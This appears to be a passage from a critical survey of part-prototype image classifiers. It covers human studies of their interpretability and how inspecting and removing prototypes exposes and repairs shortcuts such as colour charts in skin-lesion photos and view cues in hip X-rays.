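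The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. To take part, people had to answer seven practice questions correctly. Two of the ten questions in each batch had known answers, and the researchers excluded anyone who got these wrong.

In the first experiment, participants saw two prototypes from different models and chose the one that marked a relevant and identifying part of the subject, or answered "both" or "none". In the second, they saw pairs consisting of a prototype and the region it matched in a new image, and chose the pairs whose two regions showed similar things. The second experiment used the prototypes that mattered most to the model's decision. The table shows how often participants accepted each model's prototypes and matches, based on 1,304 comparisons in the first experiment and 1,984 in the second.

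| Model | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ACE (baseline) | 53.3% | 30.6% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

Deformable ProtoPNet lets the parts of a prototype shift relative to one another. SPARROW adds training terms meant to make prototypes distinct and narrow in scope, but people accepted its prototypes less often than those of the original ProtoPNet.

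People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches. The wording of the first experiment explains part of the difference. It asked participants to imagine someone pointing to the marked region and saying that the image showed a bird, a car or a lion because of this part. A bird's head passes that test easily, even if the prototype's vector encodes the file's compression. The 95 per cent acceptance rate is therefore evidence that TesNet's pictures usually show a recognisable part of the subject, but not that people know what its prototypes respond to.

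The figures for matches may be somewhat too low. The instructions asked for the pair that was closer than the other, so a participant might reject a reasonable match shown beside a better one. But this can't explain the whole result. Across the seven methods, people accepted about 36 per cent of the matches, or an average of 0.72 per comparison of two. If the methods appeared about equally often, participants must have chosen "none" in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

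When Davoodi and colleagues reduced the number of prototypes, they noticed that a model can classify accurately with little visual similarity. A TesNet with only one prototype for each of the seven animal groups was still about 88 per cent accurate, although its prototypes looked very different from the regions they matched. The model needs only a patch that is closer to the prototype of the right class than to the other six, and almost any consistent difference between seven such broad classes is enough for that.

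### Guessing what the model decided

In their third experiment, Davoodi and colleagues showed people the ten highest-scoring prototypes for an image and the regions they matched. Each prototype came with a class number and a confidence value relative to the best match. Participants guessed which class the model had predicted. Over 607 such sets, they were right 96.0 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet, 92.9 per cent for TesNet, 89.9 per cent for Deformable ProtoPNet and 85.4 per cent for SPARROW. For ProtoPool, whose prototypes belong to several classes, the figure was only 48.8 per cent.

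Davoodi and colleagues take these results to mean that people can understand how most of the models reach a decision, which seems too generous. The instructions told participants to look at the class numbers and consider how often and how strongly each class appeared. If seven of the ten prototypes carry the number 12, participants can guess that the model chose class 12 without looking at the pictures. They would probably do just as well if a bird classifier used car prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues also made the task easier by leaving out every image for which using only the top ten prototypes would have changed the prediction.

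This explains why the result is so much better than the 40 per cent in HIVE. Kim and colleagues asked whether a prediction was correct, which requires judging the matches. Davoodi and colleagues asked what the model had predicted, which requires only adding up the votes, and nobody doubted that this part of a ProtoPNet was interpretable.

Neither study asked participants to look for shortcuts, as researchers did when they had people choose prototypes to delete.

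### Many pictures for one prototype

One response to these findings is to show people more examples of each prototype. *This Looks Like Those* introduced *ProtoConcepts*, a method that represents a prototype as a ball in latent space. A patch outside the ball gets a similarity score based on its distance to the centre, while all patches inside get the same score as a patch at the edge. The model therefore treats every training patch inside the ball as an equally good picture of the prototype, and the software can show several of them.

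Training has to fill the balls without making them too large. One added loss term pulls several prototypes of the right class towards each training image, instead of just the nearest one. Another penalises large radii, so that a ball doesn't include unrelated things. There is no projection step. After training, the software removes balls that contain no training patch, because it has no patch to display for them. When the starting radius was too small, one model kept only about 61 of 202 prototypes, and accuracy fell from 85.4 to 81.5 per cent. With a suitable radius, accuracy was about the same as for the original models.

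Showing several patches instead of one can correct a reader's wrong guess about which feature matters. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, an ordinary ProtoPNet showed one patch with a red throat, and a reader would probably assume that the red mattered. The corresponding ball contained patches with red throats and patches with grey throats, all of which shared a grey head and the transition to a white breast.

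To test whether this helps, the researchers ran a study modelled on HIVE. For each of ten test images, they showed participants the explanations for the model's two highest-scoring classes and asked which class the model had predicted. Participants were right 62.1 per cent of the time with ProtoConcepts, which shows several pictures per prototype, and 51.5 per cent with ProtoPNet. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the study collected only 50 responses and used only ten images. The test accounts for variation between people but not between images, so a different ten might have given a different result.

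The balls could help find hidden features, though the study did not explore this use. Differences between the patches inside one ball don't affect the score, so if a ball contains both compressed and uncompressed heads, compression cannot matter much to that prototype, at least within the ball. If all its patches come from compressed files while half the training images are uncompressed, the prototype probably relies on compression. A person can't see this in the pictures, but a simple program could check the files.

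### Scoring matches with models of human perception

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use software to estimate how similar two images look. *Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) uses two such measures, LPIPS and DISTS. Both compare images through the internal features of neural networks and tend to agree with human judgements. A lower score means the two images look more alike.

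Their own model works with whole photographs. It stores 2,000 randomly chosen training images as vectors. Given a new image, it calculates how strongly each stored image responds and uses those strengths to mix the stored vectors. It then combines the mixture with the new image's vector. It repeats these steps 24 times and uses the final result to predict the class and reconstruct the new image. The explanation is the three stored images that responded most strongly.

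These are average LPIPS scores between test images and their best-matching prototypes:

| Image collection | ProtoPNet | ProtoViT | ProtoPFormer | Engram Memory Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.671 | 0.659 | 0.306 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.695 | 0.626 | 0.623 | 0.538 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 0.679 | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.644 |

The new model had the best scores on all five image collections in the study, including two not shown here. It improved on ProtoPFormer by 17 per cent, averaged over both measures. On the birds, LPIPS improved by only about 5 per cent, and the model recognised 68.7 per cent of them, compared with 74.1 per cent for ProtoViT. The comparison on birds is questionable because Kim and Ha's ProtoPNet recognised only 22.4 per cent and their ProtoViT was more than ten points less accurate than Baniecki and Biecek's. Measures of overall resemblance also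 favour a model that retrieves whole photographs over one that explains its decisions only by the similarity of parts.

Training without the reconstruction loss barely changed LPIPS on CIFAR-10, from 0.540 to 0.539. Kim and Ha had expected reconstruction to help, since a model that has to redraw the image must keep its visible details. Removing both loss terms that control how many prototypes the model uses had a larger effect, raising LPIPS to 0.582.

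Another of their tests more directly examined what similarity in latent space means. Kim and Ha trained the models on the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100, such as trees, without labels for the five finer classes in each group, such as pine and oak. They then checked how often the best-matching prototype belonged to the same fine class as the test image. The rate was 39.9 per cent for the Engram Memory Network, 19.5 for ProtoPFormer, 15.9 for ProtoViT and 2.3 for ProtoPNet. A model that always found the right group and then picked at random within it would score 20 per cent, although Kim and Ha give chance as 1 per cent. Measured against 20 per cent, only their own model, the Engram Memory Network, showed clear signs of matching details beyond the labels it had learned. This fits Nauta and colleagues' suspicion that training on class labels alone causes the semantic gap.

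Kim and Ha concede that they used substitutes for human judgement and ran no study with people. A perceptual score would easily detect a headlight matched to an auklet's eye. But it checks only whether patches that the model matches also look alike, which is one half of Hoffmann and colleagues' two-way condition. Two compressed photographs of the same kind of head would get a good score even if the model had matched them largely because of their compression.

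## Medical images in which prototypes exposed shortcuts

The clearest cases of prototypes helping people find a shortcut come from medicine. Researchers looked through a model's prototypes, recognised some that had nothing to do with the disease, and disabled them. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) did this with photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*.

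They trained a separate PIP-Net on each of four image collections. Every image has one of two labels, and the models learned from these labels alone. The last column gives the number of prototypes with a non-zero class weight.

| Collection | Task | Training images | Test accuracy | Prototypes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | Malignant or benign skin lesion | 19,190 | 94.1% | 119 |
| MURA | Abnormal or normal bone X-ray | 36,808 | 82.1% | 75 |
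| HIP | Hip fracture or none | 7,548 | 94.0% | 99 |
| ANKLE | Ankle fracture or none | 20,835 | 77.3% | 29 |

The HIP and ANKLE datasets came from a Dutch hospital, and the other two datasets are public. With so few prototypes, a person can look at all of them, which would be much harder with the 2,000 prototypes in a ProtoPNet for birds.

### Colour charts next to benign lesions

Nauta and colleagues chose ISIC because earlier researchers had already found a shortcut in it. Half of the benign photographs, and none of the malignant ones, include oval coloured patches used to calibrate colour. A model that calls every lesion with a patch benign will be right about all of those lesions in ordinary test photographs.

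Many of the prototypes for "benign" showed pieces of these charts. The researchers counted these prototypes using existing outlines of the charts. They classed a prototype as chart-related if at least a fifth of the image regions where it was found overlapped with a chart, and 43 prototypes qualified. They add that someone without the outlines could have picked these prototypes out by eye.

They then pasted charts into the 361 malignant test photographs. The model had classified 242 of them (67.0 per cent) as malignant without the charts, but only 33 (9.1 per cent) with them. In a clinic, such a model could classify a cancer as benign because of a chart beside it. This test is better evidence of a shortcut than the relevance maps for the horse photographs with the watermark, because it measures how the prediction changes when somebody adds the cue.

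### Switching a prototype off

PIP-Net's class scores are sums of points from its prototypes, so setting a prototype's weights to zero removes its points and leaves the others unchanged, without any retraining. For one photograph from the malignant class with a pasted chart, the benign class scored 271.7 points and the malignant class 48.1. After the researchers switched off the chart-related prototypes, the benign score fell to 0.2 and the malignant score stayed at 48.1, so the prediction became correct.

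| Test photographs | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| All unaltered photographs | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with a chart | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without a chart | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a chart pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

The repair removed most of the damage and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. Benign photographs with a chart had activated an average of 13.6 prototypes and now activated 2.6, which were enough to classify nearly all of these photographs correctly. Accuracy fell slightly on benign photographs without a chart, probably because a prototype could count as chart-related even if most of its matches lay on skin. Switching off such a prototype also removed some legitimate evidence.

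Pasting in a chart still lowers the repaired model's accuracy on the 361 malignant photographs by 3.6 percentage points, or 13 photographs. Some charts may cover part of the lesion. The remaining prototypes may also still respond slightly to the chart, since a grid position near it can include some of its pixels.

The same kind of repair had failed on the stop signs, where removing two ProtoPNet prototypes left eight others that responded to the yellow square. Several differences could explain the contrasting results. Every stop sign in the failed repair had the square, but half of the benign lesions had no chart, so the model also had to learn what benign skin looks like. PIP-Net's softmax also discourages several prototypes from responding strongly at the same position.

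The most important difference may be that Nauta and colleagues removed every prototype their rule could find. They did not test a partial repair. In the photograph described above, the charts supplied about 271.5 of the benign points, and the prediction would have stayed wrong unless the repair removed more than 82 per cent of those points. If the chart prototypes contributed about equally, removing half of them would not have changed the diagnosis.

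Nauta and colleagues suggest retraining the class weights afterwards to improve accuracy. In the stop-sign experiments, however, retraining on the same biased images restored much of the model's dependence on the square. Retraining on a small set of images without the unwanted correlation seems safer, and they cite research in which this worked.

The experiment shows that PIP-Net's prototypes depicted a real shortcut recognisably and led to a repair that worked. But the researchers knew about the charts before they trained the model, so it doesn't show how often someone without that knowledge would notice them.

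### A view taken only in the emergency room

The hip X-rays are a better test of whether prototypes can help people discover shortcuts. Nauta and colleagues looked through the prototypes and noticed that 20 of the 42 for "fracture" responded only to images taken from one angle. The hospital uses this view only in the emergency room, for patients who cannot move, and the images sometimes show the edge of the bed. These patients are much more likely to have a broken hip, so the view itself predicts a fracture.

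When the researchers switched off all 20 prototypes, both classes scored zero for roughly half of the images with this view, which PIP-Net treats as abstaining. In one example, the fracture score dropped from 121.0 to 0.0. They conclude that the model had based its decision on the view alone for some of these images.

This conclusion is less secure than the one about the charts. A prototype that responds only to the emergency-room view could encode either the view itself or what a fracture looks like from that angle. Switching it off would produce a zero score in both cases. Emergency-room images of patients without a fracture would help separate the two explanations, since a model that relies on the view should wrongly classify many of them as fractures. Nauta and colleagues report no such test.

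It is also debatable whether the view is a shortcut. It will probably continue to predict fractures in this hospital, so the model may keep performing well on new patients. But a doctor who ordered the view already knows that the patient can't move, and wants the model to show whether the bone is broken. By the definition based on intention, the view is a shortcut even if it never lowers the model's accuracy there.

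Some other prototypes revealed mistakes in the data. One ankle prototype for "fracture" showed casts and splints, which appear in images from follow-up visits that the hospital had meant to exclude. A bone prototype for metal implants also matched an image labelled "normal", although metal counts as abnormal in that collection. Another bone prototype, for "normal", showed rotated text. Because PIP-Net forms its first prototypes without labels, some show patterns that the final model ignores, such as text in the corner of a few hip X-rays.

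Other prototypes were harder to judge. A few in the ankle model had non-zero class weights but lay on soft tissue at the top of the foot or ankle, which has no known medical relevance. The second most important fracture prototype for hips lay on the break in some images and below it in others. Looking at the prototypes did not show what information these regions contain, and Nauta and colleagues leave the question open.

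### Blur and tissue borders on microscope slides

Scanned tissue slides are so large that software has to cut each one into thousands of patches, and often only the slide as a whole has a label, such as "tumour". Learning from such labels is called multiple instance learning. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProtoMIL, which learns a list of visual concepts before it learns to classify the slides. Like a prototype, each concept is a vector that people see as image patches, but ProtoMIL has no projection step and doesn't measure the distance between a patch and a stored example.

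It begins with an existing pathology network called CONCH, which turns each patch into a vector x of 512 numbers. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites x as a longer list h of 2,048 numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

h = ReLU(W · x + b)

rebuilt x = h₁ · f₁ + h₂ · f₂ + … + h₂₀₄₈ · f₂₀₄₈

W and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each fᵢ is a learned vector that stands for one concept, and hᵢ is how strongly that concept is present. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its rebuilt version, plus a penalty of 0.0003 times the sum of the entries in h. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to use few concepts for each patch. A patch had about ten on average, and only 74 of the 2,048 concepts appeared across 7.7 million patches.

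To illustrate a concept, Sun and colleagues showed the ten patches with the highest hᵢ from a sample of 20,000. A pathologist judged that 75 per cent of the concepts found in one slide collection, and 86 per cent in the other, captured a single tissue feature.

The classifier gives each patch an attention score, and the scores for a slide add up to 1. A concept's contribution to a class is its class weight times the attention-weighted sum of its values in the patches. Suppose a slide has two patches with attention scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and a concept with a class weight of 3 has values of 2 and 1 in them. The concept contributes 3 · (0.8 · 2 + 0.2 · 1) = 5.4 points to the class.

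Sun and colleagues name ink, air bubbles and out-of-focus areas as typical flaws on slides. They examined all 74 concepts and found five that represented artefacts. In the model for prostate tissue, three of the ten concepts that contributed most showed out-of-focus areas and tissue borders, and had no diagnostic meaning. They set the unwanted concepts' values to zero and retrained the classifier.

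| Slides | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon16 (breast cancer that has spread) | 90.7% | 92.6% | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| PANDA (prostate cancer) | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.970 | 0.964 |

The changes are small, go in different directions, and are reported without margins of error, so the safest reading is that performance stayed about the same. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove such concepts, but it doesn't show that the model became more reliable. Blur may have had little effect on the original predictions, or the new classifier may have recovered the same information from other concepts.

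Sun and colleagues report that the disabled concepts no longer affect the predictions, which follows from setting them to zero. A pathologist also found the remaining concepts more relevant. But they did not run a test like the one with pasted colour charts, in which the cue is varied independently of the label. Blurring some healthy and some cancerous slides would have shown whether blur still changed the prediction.

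### What a clinician would have to sort through

Ordinary inspections may be less successful than the examples above. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) measured the quality of all the prototypes in three models trained on mammograms. They compared ProtoPNet and PIP-Net with BRAIxProtoPNet++, a version of ProtoPNet that also learns from an ordinary classifier and takes each prototype from a different image.

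They used CBIS-DDSM, a collection of 3,103 mammograms in which experts have marked and described the lesions. For each prototype, they found the ten training patches that matched it best. If at least one of the ten contained the centre of a marked lesion, they counted the prototype as relevant. They also assigned it to a category, such as an oval mass with a clear edge, based on the lesions in its patches. The table gives averages over three training runs.

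| | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes in use | 400 | 400 | 90 |
| Relevant to a lesion | 36% | 30% | 28% |
| Different categories per relevant prototype | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Share of the 132 categories covered | 12% | 25% | 10% |

In one run of BRAIxProtoPNet++, 135 of the 400 prototypes were relevant, and these represented 33 categories. The other 265 matched no lesion in any of their ten best patches. To check this model, a clinician would have to look at 4,000 patches, most of them showing normal tissue, edges or background, and many of the relevant prototypes would repeat one another. One run of PIP-Net was much easier to check because it had only 48 prototypes, of which 16 were relevant and represented ten categories. But PIP-Net's number of prototypes varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 83.

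Even the relevant prototypes were often unclear. On average, between two and four of a prototype's ten patches showed its most common type of abnormality, either a mass or a calcification, depending on the model. A clinician might see one or two masses among patches of ordinary tissue and have no good way to name the prototype.

This makes a shortcut harder to recognise. The colour charts stood out because they were strange objects in photographs of skin. But if two thirds of a model's prototypes lie away from any lesion, that location is no longer a warning sign. Some of these prototypes may be legitimate, since normal tissue can be evidence for "benign". The problem also occurs outside mammography. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) reports a skin-lesion model in which 10 of the 21 prototypes were off the lesion or duplicated another.

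The prototypes that showed only black background are especially hard to interpret. Pathak and colleagues expect these to contribute little, but in one cancer case, ProtoPNet's three most active prototypes included black regions and edges. The black area contains no anatomy, so a prototype there might encode image noise, background brightness, or information from the nearby breast that reached the grid position through its receptive field. A clinician could not tell these apart by looking at the prototype, since each would appear as a black square.

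A prototype whose displayed region misses the lesion may still depend on the lesion, because ProtoPNet's display has errors. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge this and leave improving the display and testing the prototypes with clinicians to future work. They suggest that clinicians could first discuss and name the prototypes, then correct the names during everyday use.

### Cues that the pictures would not show

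Someone who knew the images could see the colour charts, the emergency-room view and the blurred tissue. Each cue also had its own prototypes or concepts, which the researchers could switch off while keeping the rest. The charts, casts and blurred patches were local, so a small picture could show them. The emergency-room view affects the whole image, but it changes the visible anatomy, and the researchers could recognise it from the X-rays.

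Scanner noise or a difference in exposure may have none of these properties. Like a compression trace, it covers the whole image, so a fracture prototype can encode it together with the break, and the prototype's picture can still look sensible. Switching the prototype off would remove the evidence of the fracture along with the noise.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a real case in which an ordinary network detected hip fractures partly by the type of scanner. The hip PIP-Net has the same task. The Dutch hospital took its hip X-rays between 2005 and 2018, probably with more than one machine. If the emergency room had its own machine, the 22 fracture prototypes that stayed switched on could still encode that machine's noise. Nothing in the results shows that they do, but looking at the prototypes'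 pictures would not rule it out.

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) lists differences in image quality between scanners among the difficulties of using part-prototype models in medicine. Networks may also recognise race in chest X-rays partly from how staff took the images. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) distinguish artefacts with a clear location, such as rulers and sticking plasters, from those without one, such as a slight shift in colour or brightness from a different scanner. They describe a method for finding more examples of a known artefact, which learns a direction in latent space from a few affected images and then ranks all other images by how far they lie in that direction. The artefact doesn't need a clear location, so the method could in principle find a brightness shift, but someone has to identify the first affected images.

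A model with perfectly accurate highlighting would have the same difficulty. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, cut each chest X-ray into 64 squares, classify every square separately and average the results. No information can pass from one square to another, so the map shows exactly how much each square contributed. For one patient whom the model wrongly diagnosed with a collapsed lung, the map traced the course of a chest tube, which is part of the treatment for that condition. But Wienholt and colleagues warn that a manufacturer's image processing or a characteristic contrast would affect all the squares about equally, and the map would be too uniform to reveal the cause. (They also trained ProtoPNet and PIP-Net to recognise 14 findings in the same X-rays, with the published default settings. ProtoPNet stayed close to chance and PIP-Net worked for only a few findings,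 so not every medical task yields a prototype model worth inspecting.)

Adebayo and colleagues came closest to testing whether people notice such cues in medical images, but they studied explanations of ordinary networks, not part-prototype models. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes made it reassign more than 85 per cent of them to the class with the planted cue. They then compared three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for concepts chosen in advance, and lists of the most influential training images. If a person knew what to look for, heatmaps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. None of the three reliably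 revealed a cue that the person did not know about.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Participants who had not been told about possible cues failed to detect the problem, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had been told, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible cues.

Prototypes might reveal visible cues better than heatmaps do. Heatmaps explain one image at a time, so someone who has no image with the hospital tag is unlikely to find out about it. PIP-Net's list of prototypes shows the colour charts even to someone whose own photographs contain none. The list has no such advantage for invisible cues, because it shows nothing unusual.

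No study appears to have planted scanner noise or an exposure difference in medical images and then tested whether people who inspect a part-prototype model can find it. Suitable images would be easy to make. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) simulates image-acquisition noise by filtering out a ring of frequencies from photographs of the retina, and uses it as a confounder for detecting drusen, small deposits under the retina. The benchmark compares ways of training a network to ignore the noise and does not test whether people can find it by looking at prototypes. For part-prototype models, the closest experiment is Hoffmann and colleagues' work with compressed bird photographs, in which they did not ask people to look for traces of compression.

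## Removing prototypes that rely on shortcuts

Nauta and colleagues repaired their skin-lesion model by switching off the prototypes for colour charts, but a similar repair failed on the stop signs, where other prototypes also responded to the yellow square. Two systems, ProtoPDebug and Proto-RSet, are meant to make such repairs more reliable. In both, a person reviews the prototypes and rejects the bad ones. ProtoPDebug then retrains the prototypes to keep them away from the rejected image parts, while Proto-RSet leaves the remaining prototypes unchanged and recalculates only their class weights.

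### Why deletion is fragile

In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why deleting a prototype may not be enough. If the remaining prototypes are retrained, one of them can learn the same shortcut again. If only the class weights are retrained, the remaining prototypes may be too poor to classify anything, because a model can fit its training data using a strong shortcut and learn little else.

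They illustrate both problems with a ProtoPNet trained on bird photographs with planted coloured squares. The model had two prototypes per species, and for one species both had learned the square, so deleting them would have left that species with no prototypes. When the researchers added a loss term that pushes a species' prototypes apart, one prototype still learned the square and the other matched something irrelevant.

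An earlier method, IAIA-BL, keeps all the prototypes and penalises those that match pixels a person has marked as irrelevant, but each mark applies to only one image. With ProtoPDebug, a person gives feedback on the prototypes instead, so rejecting a patch of sky applies to similar patches in every image.

### Forgetting and remembering

For each prototype, ProtoPDebug shows the user the training images that match it best, five for birds and ten for X-rays, with the matching region highlighted. If the user rejects a region, the software cuts it out, runs it through the backbone and stores the resulting vector in a list of forbidden parts. The user can forbid a part for one class or for all of them. Regions that look especially good can go on a list of approved parts. The model then trains again with two extra loss terms:

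forgetting loss = the highest similarity between any prototype of a class and any part forbidden for it, averaged over classes

remembering loss = minus the lowest similarity between any prototype of a class and any part approved for it, averaged over classes

total loss = ProtoPNet's usual loss + λ₁ · forgetting loss + λ₂ · remembering loss

Suppose a species has two prototypes, whose similarities to a forbidden patch of sky are 5 and 2. The forgetting term for this species is the larger value, 5, so training pushes the first prototype away from the patch. Once its similarity drops below 2, the second prototype determines the term, and training pushes that one away too. Unlike deletion, the penalty also covers prototypes that start to learn the shortcut later. After training, the user inspects the prototypes again, and the process ends when she finds none to reject.

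### Planted squares and natural backgrounds

In their first experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues took five bird species and added a coloured square to every training photograph of three of them, using a different colour for each species. The test photographs had no squares, so the shortcut could not help there. They gave ProtoPDebug one example of each square at the start of training. On the test photographs, it did as well as a ProtoPNet trained without any squares. IAIA-BL did no better than an ordinary ProtoPNet when given masks for three images, and even with masks for all the images it did worse than the ProtoPNet trained without squares.

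This is good evidence that the forgetting loss works if the forbidden examples are right. But no user had to find the squares, and ProtoPDebug sometimes learned to use water in the background instead, which nobody had forbidden.

The second experiment used natural backgrounds and real users. The researchers looked for species for which background matters by pasting birds onto the backgrounds of other species and comparing ProtoPNets trained with and without backgrounds. They focused on the five most affected of 20 species. In each round, ten people recruited online judged whether a highlighted region covered part of the bird or only background, and the researchers rejected a region if at least 80 per cent chose background. Judging an image took about six seconds, and agreement was 96 per cent.

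In the first round, people rejected 19 of 97 regions, including branches and sky. The retrained model mostly avoided these but learned the sea as a prototype for one species. After a second correction, people accepted all the prototypes. The table gives the F1 score for each species.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 |
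| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The share of the prototypes' strongest activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.90, although the paper's starting figures for the ten individual prototypes average 0.72, not 0.68. For the seaside sparrow, the share rose from 0.79 to 0.95, but recognition hardly changed. A prototype can move onto the bird without becoming more useful. It may also still depend on pixels outside the highlighted region, because the share is calculated from ProtoPNet's enlarged activation maps.

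The paper doesn't explicitly say which photographs the scores come from, but it describes swapping the backgrounds as a step in creating the dataset, so they probably come from the swapped photographs. If so, this experiment also tests the model on data in which the background no longer predicts the species. Bontempelli and colleagues chose the species for which background did the most harm, so the gain would probably be smaller for others.

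### Chest X-rays with many shortcuts

The researchers also trained a model to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues had earlier found that a classifier trained on these X-rays relied heavily on annotations and on traces of how staff had taken the images. Members of the lab gave the feedback and rejected only obvious mistakes, such as matches on elbows or areas outside the body. Over the rounds of correction, the F1 score on test images from other collections rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

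The remembering loss mattered here. Without it, the score in the last round was 0.40. Shortcuts were so common in these images that a model trained only to avoid certain features had trouble finding better ones.

This test is harder to interpret than the one with the squares. Images from other collections should lack many of the cues specific to the training set, so the improvement is encouraging. But the test set also combines two collections, and an unnoticed difference between them could still correlate with the diagnosis. The F1 score of 0.54 is also low enough that the model may still rely on shortcuts that nobody rejected.

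### Choosing among many good last layers

ProtoPDebug has to retrain the model after each round. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* by describing many good models in advance. A Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is close to the lowest possible. Finding this set for a whole neural network is infeasible, so their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and varies only the class weights.

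With everything else fixed, the training loss is a bowl-shaped function of the weights and has a single lowest point. Let w be a list of weights, w\* the best list, and H a matrix that describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction from w\*. Near the lowest point,

loss(w) ≈ loss(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

Proto-RSet accepts all weights for which this approximate loss stays below a limit, usually 1.1 times the lowest loss. These weights form an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in many dimensions. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which restricts the weights to a flat plane. Any point where the plane meets the ellipsoid is an acceptable model without the prototype. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, the software reports that it cannot remove the prototype within the limit.

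Suppose a model has only two prototypes, with best weights of 3 and 2. If u and v are the changes in these weights, the loss might be

loss ≈ 0.50 + 0.01u² + 0.015uv + 0.0075v²

and the limit is 0.55. Removing the first prototype means u = −3. If the other weight stays at 2, the loss rises to 0.59, which is too high. If the other weight rises to 5, the loss is only about 0.52, so the removal is possible.

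The second prototype can replace the first so well because the two tend to match the same training images. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype of the least auklet from a real model, Proto-RSet similarly raised another prototype's weight from 5.014 to 9.029. This is harmless if the prototype that gains weight shows a beak. But if the rejected prototype responded to an orange patch, the best replacement on the training images may well be another prototype that responds to the patch, as with the retrained weights on the stop signs.

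On photographs of birds, cars and dogs, Proto-RSet took less than 20 minutes to prepare the set for each trained model, and at most a few seconds for each removal. Test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly after the researchers removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes. Deleting the prototypes outright and optimising the other weights again also preserved accuracy, but took longer. Proto-RSet's main advantages are therefore its speed and its warning when a removal would reduce accuracy too much.

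### The user study with coloured patches

Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether people without special training could use the system. They added a coloured patch to every training photograph of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, and left the photographs of the other 100 species unchanged. Each patch was a fifth of the photograph's width and height and was placed at random. They deliberately chose a ProtoPNet that did much better on the training photographs than on the validation photographs, which had no patches.

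Participants recruited online had to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a colour patch. On average, they removed 80.8 of the model's 1,509 prototypes. The researchers had counted 27 as clearly confounded, intending this as a minimum. They then used each participant's choices as input to four methods. The table shows averages and standard deviations over 31 participants.

| Method | Computation time | Change in accuracy |
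|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 points |
| Removal with retraining | 8.4 ± 0.2 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 points |
| Removal without retraining | 0.0 minutes | −6.4 ± 2.9 points |

Proto-RSet needed about 1/45 of ProtoPDebug's computation time. The relative saving is smaller for the whole repair, because participants took 33.6 minutes with Proto-RSet, nearly all of it looking at prototypes. With the same inspection time, ProtoPDebug would take a little over two hours. ProtoPDebug's average accuracy was slightly better, but its large standard deviation means that some of its models improved considerably and others became much worse.

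"Removal with retraining" only penalises the weights of rejected prototypes while it retrains the last layer, and in the researchers' other tests these prototypes regained some weight. Proto-RSet sets the weights to exactly zero, so the prototypes stay deleted.

The study probably overstates how well ordinary users would do. The researchers excluded 20 of the 51 people who finished, either for finding at most two of the 27 prototypes or for removing more than two from images without a patch. The remaining participants knew exactly what to look for, and the patches were large and brightly coloured.

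### No gain on photographs without patches

The accuracy changes in the table were measured on validation photographs without patches. Proto-RSet's models did very slightly worse on them, although a model that had stopped relying on the patches might be expected to do better, as ProtoPDebug did in its own experiment with planted squares.

The repair may still have worked. The patch prototypes may have scored low on photographs without patches and so lowered accuracy little there, while the other prototypes recognised the bird. The repair would then have had little accuracy to regain. But the result also doesn't show that the repaired models stopped using the patches. A direct test would have been to paste one species' patch onto photographs of another species and count the changed predictions, as Nauta and colleagues did with the colour charts. Donnelly and colleagues report no such test.

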